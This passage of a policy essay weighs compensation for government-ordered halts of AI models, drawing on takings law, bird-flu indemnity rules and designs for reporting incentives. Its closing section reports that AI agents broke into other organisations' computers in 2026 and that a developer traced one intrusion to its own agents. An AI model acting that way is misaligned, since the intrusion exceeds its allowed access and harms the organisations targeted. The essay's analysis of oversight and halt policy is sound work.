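A model that would have done no harm is a harder case. In the earlier invented example, a halt was worthwhile at a 2 percent risk of disaster, so 98 of every 100 such halts would stop a model that would not have caused a disaster. The developer can complain that it is paying for the public's caution, but a company that exposes other people to a 2 percent chance of losing $100 billion imposes a cost on them even if nothing goes wrong. Police who take a car with failing brakes off the road owe the driver nothing, although she might have got home safely. The developer has a better complaint if officials misjudged the risk, for instance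 by relying on a faulty test.

In *Property, Utility, and Fairness* (1967), the law professor Frank Michelman argued that the government should compensate people when settlement costs are lower than demoralisation costs. Settlement costs are the time and money needed to work out and pay claims. Demoralisation costs include the distress of people who lose without payment, and the production that society loses when others fear the same treatment. Under this test, the government should pay if handling claims over a halt would cost $40 million and refusing them would scare away $90 million worth of useful work. The compensation itself isn't counted, because it only moves money from one person to another.

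He also proposed a test of fairness, under which refusing payment is fair if the loser could see the refusal as part of a general practice that exposes people like her to less long-run risk than a practice of paying would. Because a rival's disaster would hurt it too, a developer could accept unpaid halts on this basis if they were rare and applied to every comparably dangerous model, but not if officials singled out companies they disliked.

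### Would payment protect unpopular companies?

If a government can halt a company's product without paying compensation, it can punish its critics at little expense. Suspicions that the June 2026 order to Anthropic was such a punishment are unproven, but they show why companies worry about this.

Compensation would help a company halted for political reasons, but it would do little to prevent such orders, because the award would come years later from the Judgment Fund. A small company might fail in the meantime. Requiring officials to show their evidence to a judge within days would protect companies better. A halt law should also fix the compensation formula in advance, because officials who could choose the amount could use generous settlements to reward companies they liked.

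Treating similar models alike would reduce the losses as well as the risk of abuse. In the earlier example of a six-month training halt, $2 billion of the developer's $2.5 billion loss came from rivals catching up. If officials had stopped all the leading developers at once, each would have lost mainly the rent on its idle chips.

### Did investors already accept the risk?

Investors in AI companies know that governments may restrict dangerous models, so they can pay less for the shares. If a share is worth $100 normally but $60 if the government halts the company's model, and investors put the chance of a halt at 10 percent, they will pay about $96. An investor who buys at that price and receives $40 in compensation after a halt is being paid for a risk that the $4 discount already covered on average.

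This is a good argument against paying investors who bought after the risk became clear. It is weaker against founders and early investors, who got no discount for that risk. It also becomes circular if pushed too far, because Congress could then avoid paying any compensation by announcing that it might take anything. Investors should expect restrictions on dangerous products but shouldn't have to expect unlawful orders.

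A promise of full payment would also make halts harder to order as the industry grows. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that large investments dependent on continued AI progress will make restraint politically harder. If the government insured those investments, investors would have less reason to hold back, and taxpayers would owe more by the time officials ordered a halt.

### Why does the government pay for infected chickens?

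The United States has long paid owners whose property it destroys to stop a danger. When officials order a flock destroyed because of highly pathogenic avian influenza, a severe form of bird flu, the Department of Agriculture pays the owner the birds' market value. An outbreak of the disease affected 212 million birds between February 2022 and April 9, 2026, including those in 1,005 commercial flocks, according to the World Organisation for Animal Health's *United States Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza Update* (2026).

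Congress chose to pay these poultry owners, although many would receive almost nothing under the comparison that Judge Wheeler used for AIG. Infected birds would probably have died anyway, according to *Payment of Indemnity and Compensation for Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (Federal Register, 2024), the notice setting out the Agriculture Department's current rules. The old decisions about diseased horses also suggest that an owner has a weak constitutional claim to payment for an infected animal.

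One reason is that officials depend on farmers to report the disease. A farmer who expects to lose everything may prefer to "shoot, shovel and shut up", a phrase used in a Michigan State University presentation on culling. Each day a case goes unreported gives the virus more time to spread.

Payment creates a different problem, because a farmer who knows the government will cover her losses has less reason to keep the virus out. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss.

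### Rewarding prevention and fining silence

*Livestock Disease Indemnity Design When Moral Hazard is Followed by Adverse Selection* (Gramig, Horan and Wolf, 2008) analyses a case in which a farmer knows how carefully she protects her animals and whether any are sick, while the government knows neither.

Suppose the farmer's normal profit is *π* and she buys *b* units of protection at *w* per unit. She earns *π* − *wb* while her herd is healthy. An infection costs her *L* in lost animals and interrupted business, and the government pays her *T*, so she is left with *π* − *L* + *T*. If the government covers her whole loss, *T* equals *L* and she ends up with *π*, which is more than a healthy farm earns after spending anything on protection. She therefore has a reason to prevent the loss only if she bears some of it.

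Cutting the payment makes silence more attractive, so Gramig and colleagues add a fine. In a simplified version that ignores later years and the farmer's dislike of risk, suppose she can secretly sell the sick animals for *s*, and officials have a chance *q* of catching her. If they do, she gets the payment minus a fine *f*. Reporting is at least as profitable as hiding when:

*T* ≥ *q*(*T* − *f*) + (1 − *q*)*s*

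If the government pays the owner $40,000, a secret sale would bring $60,000 and the chance of detection is one in four, the fine must be at least $60,000 to keep hiding from being more profitable than reporting. With a $60,000 fine, the owner can expect $40,000 either way.

Because the fine gets farmers to report, officials can use the payment to encourage prevention. They can't see how careful a farmer was, but they can see how much of her herd is infected. Gramig and colleagues would pay relatively more when a small share of the herd is infected, because that suggests good precautions, and less when infection is widespread. American payments instead rise with the number of infected animals. Belgium and the Netherlands came closer to the proposed rule by paying nothing for animals that had already died and only part of the value of diseased ones, so farmers lost money by waiting to report.

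Gramig and colleagues acknowledge that this signal is poor for very contagious diseases, including severe bird flu, because even a careful farm can lose its whole flock. If officials could observe precautions directly, the best rule would be a simpler one that paid only farms meeting a set standard.

### How the bird flu rules changed

The Department of Agriculture has gradually moved toward paying only farms that take precautions. During the 2014–15 bird flu outbreak, it initially paid owners in full whether or not they had a plan for keeping the virus out. That outbreak cost the government nearly $1 billion, including $200 million for the birds. In 2016 the department began requiring larger farms to declare that they had such a plan and were following it. In 2018 it added audits at least every two years, though these consisted mainly of paperwork.

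By November 2024 the next outbreak had cost more than $1.4 billion, of which $1.25 billion went to compensation. The department had paid about $227 million for birds on farms that were infected more than once. Sixty-seven commercial farms had been infected at least twice, and 19 of them at least three times.

Since December 31, 2024, larger farms that have been infected must pass an inspection, normally in person, before they restock. A farm that restocks without passing gets nothing for the new birds if the virus returns. After the first inspection, these farms must pass a video inspection every six months until their state is free of the disease. Farms in a buffer zone near an outbreak must pass an inspection before bringing in birds that they want the government to cover. APHIS, the department's animal health agency, said that owners who failed to make the corrections its auditors recommended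 would not be paid for later infections in the same outbreak.

The Federal Register notice says the rule should stop producers from neglecting precautions in the belief that the government will pay. But the figures for repeat infections don't prove that compensation made farmers careless. Wild birds were the main source of the virus, and some farms are closer to wetlands than others. The $227 million may also include payments for the farms' first infections. The department found that previously infected farms that volunteered for audits had no new infection in the next 180 days, but farmers who volunteer may be more careful than others.

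The department has also begun paying more for prevention. Its 2025 strategy offered up to $500 million to cover as much as 75 percent of the cost of fixing the worst weaknesses on farms, according to The National Provisioner's *USDA invests $1 billion in avian influenza strategy*. Tonsor and Schulz (2018) quote a finding by Wang and Hennessy that subsidising prevention is generally better than subsidising culling. But the government also raised its payments for destroyed birds, and USDA reported in 2025 that it had paid more than $70 million since the increase took effect that February.

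Federal payments cover the birds but not the time a farm stands empty. Pennsylvania fills part of that gap with a fund that also helps farms forced to pause because of infections nearby. The fund had paid $15.9 million to 300 poultry businesses, an average of $53,000 each, according to the Pennsylvania Department of Agriculture's *Shapiro Administration’s Targeted Investments in Prevention, Response, Recovery Are Making a Difference*. Some of that money was for precautions.

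### Would similar payments make AI developers careful?

Suppose a halt costs an AI developer $300 million. Of this, $120 million is idle costs, such as chip rent and wages that it must keep paying, and $180 million is lost profit. The developer can spend $50 million on safety tests before release, which would cut the chance of a halt from 30 percent to 10 percent. Its expected costs, in millions of dollars, depend on what the government pays after a halt:

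| Payment after a halt | Cost with tests | Cost without tests | Does it test? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 90 | Yes |
| The full loss | 50 | 0 | No |
| Idle costs | 68 | 54 | No |
| Idle costs, but only if it ran the tests | 68 | 90 | Yes |

Paying a halted developer's full loss removes its reason to test, and so does paying its idle costs whether or not it tested. But paying idle costs only to developers that ran the tests gives them a stronger reason to test than paying nothing does. The argument that compensation subsidises reckless development therefore holds only for payments that don't depend on precautions.

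This result assumes that auditors can tell good tests from bad ones. Poultry auditors check a farm against 14 established principles and can look for holes in a barn. Auditors of AI models have less reliable measures. Barnett notes that benchmarks often miss important capabilities and are hard to translate into a level of risk. AI audits could therefore become a formality, as the paper audits of 2018 were.

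Developers also have more to gain from silence than farmers do, because a dangerous model can go on earning money, while a sick flock will soon be worthless. Suppose a halt costs a developer $300 million, and officials will order one if the developer reports a flaw but have a one-in-four chance of finding the flaw otherwise. Without compensation, the fine for hiding the flaw must be at least $900 million to make reporting no more expensive than hiding, on average. If developers who report recover the $120 million of their loss that comes from idle costs, a fine of $420 million is enough.

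A better chance of detection does more to encourage reporting. If officials had a three-in-four chance of finding the flaw, a fine of $100 million would be enough to make the developer report it without compensation. These figures leave out the developer's liability for any harm the flaw causes, which is a further reason to report it. Barnett recommends compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and suggests placing permanent inspectors inside AI companies. Those measures would probably secure more reports than compensation would, although compensation could make companies less hostile to the measures.

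### Comparing the designs

Congress could pay halted developers nothing, as under the July 2026 versions of the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act. That is cheap and gives developers a reason to prevent halts, but it leaves them uncompensated for an official mistake unless they win a constitutional claim.

A law could instead pay only for mistaken or unlawful orders. This is the fairest starting point, since a developer whose model posed no unusual risk has done nothing to deserve the loss. The law would have to define a mistake as a wrong assessment of the risk, because otherwise nearly every successful precaution would look mistaken once no harm occurred. Officials would have a reason to deny their errors, so somebody outside the agency should decide whether an order was mistaken. This design would pay nothing to a developer that is lawfully halted after reporting a real flaw in its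 own model.

A halt law could reimburse a developer's idle costs, such as rent and wages, but not its lost profit. Idle costs are easier to verify than a profit forecast, and a developer that still loses its profit has some reason to avoid a halt. The payments would need an end date, or a developer might delay its repairs. AI laws give little guidance on setting one. Perez surveyed forty laws and other governance instruments and found that none fully explained when a stopped system may resume. A halt law could pay for a fixed period, then keep paying only while the developer waits for officials to examine its repair.

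The law could also reduce a developer's payment for late reporting and refuse it altogether for concealment or breach of the order. Officials would sometimes struggle to detect a breach, because model weights are easy to copy and Barnett describes verifying that a developer has deleted every copy as an unsolved problem. The law should therefore let the government reclaim the money if a hidden copy turns up later.

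An industry-funded pool would spare taxpayers the cost of compensating developers for justified halts. Contributions could depend on each company's safety record, which would give developers a reason to improve it. Rivals would have some reason to contribute, since they gain customers when a competitor's model goes offline. But a few large companies might use control of the pool to exclude newcomers, and one incident could halt several members at once and exhaust the money. The pool should not cover unlawful orders, because developers shouldn't have to pay for the government's misconduct.

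For the $300 million loss, suppose that the idle-cost rule pays half if the developer reports a danger late. The pool covers idle costs after the first $20 million, makes the same reduction, and gets 30 percent of its money from the halted developer. The developer would receive these amounts, in millions of dollars:

| Situation | Payment only for mistaken or unlawful orders | Idle costs | Industry pool |
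|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Justified order, prompt report | 0 | 120 | 100 (70 after its own contribution) |
| Justified order, late report | 0 | 60 | 50 (35 after its own contribution) |
| Mistaken order, honest developer | 300 | 120 | 100 (70 after its own contribution) |
| Concealment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A combination of these rules would work better than any one of them. The pool could cover part of the idle costs of developers that had passed their audits and reported promptly, and the Treasury could pay the rest of the $300 million if the order proved mistaken or unlawful.

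### Who would decide the amount?

Arbitrators could settle these claims faster than a court. The pesticide law in *Monsanto* let a company rely on a competitor's safety data if it offered to pay. If the two could not agree on the amount, an arbitrator set it, and courts could overturn the award only for fraud, misrepresentation or other misconduct. The Supreme Court upheld that limit on court review in 1985. Musser thinks if an AI law had a similar scheme, judges would be less likely to question the amounts awarded.

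In the pesticide scheme, the company that paid had received useful data. Nobody receives an asset when officials halt a model, so the law would have to specify who pays and what the arbitrators should compare the developer's position with. Without that comparison, the arbitrators would face the same argument that divided the experts in the AIG trial.

### Can developers accept the terms in advance?

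Congress could require a licence to train or sell powerful models and include the payment terms in it. Mark and Scher describe a system in which developers need government approval to train a model, publish its weights or offer access to it, and they give aircraft, drug and nuclear regulation as examples. A developer that took the licence would know from the start when officials could halt its work and how much the government would pay.

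Two cases about failed banks suggest that courts would give such terms considerable weight. In *California Housing Securities v. United States* (1992), federal officials had taken over a savings and loan association, and its shareholder argued that they had physically occupied its property. The Federal Circuit found no taking because the association had chosen to enter a heavily regulated industry and obtain federal deposit insurance, so it never had the right to keep regulators out if it got into trouble.

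The same court applied this reasoning in *Golden Pacific Bancorp v. United States* (1994), after the federal regulator of national banks had declared a New York bank insolvent and closed it. In both cases officials took control of the whole business, which goes well beyond an order to suspend one product.

AI developers have made no comparable bargain. They have no federal charter, and the government doesn't insure their customers' money. A licensing law could create such a bargain, at least for future models.

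The main objection is the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which limits the government's power to make people give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1987, California would give a couple a permit to replace their beach house only if they let the public walk across their land. The Court held that the state had to pay for this right of way, because the condition didn't address the problem the new house was expected to cause, a blocked view of the sea from the road.

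That case concerned land, and courts might not apply it to AI licences. Even if they did, a condition that lets officials halt a dangerous model should be defensible, because it is closely related to the reason for requiring a licence. A condition that waives payment for unlawful orders is much harder to defend because it has nothing to do with making the model safe, so Congress would be wise to leave it out.

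### The voluntary pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused some training without being ordered to and without compensation. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run of one type of training on hold until August 28 (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

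The pauses show that developers will sometimes bear the cost of sitting idle themselves. They had strong reasons to that summer, after their own models had broken into other organisations' computers, and they chose what to stop and when to resume. A halt law matters most when a developer disagrees with officials about the danger, and the pauses are weak evidence of how a company would react to a long halt it thought unnecessary.

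They are even weaker evidence of whether companies would report dangers that nobody else had noticed. In the best-known incident, Perez recounts, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, when another company was already investigating.

Developers may be more willing to stop if their rivals must stop too. That July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to deliberately slow AI development. A company that fears losing its lead would gain more from a halt that also covered its competitors than from compensation for its idle chips.
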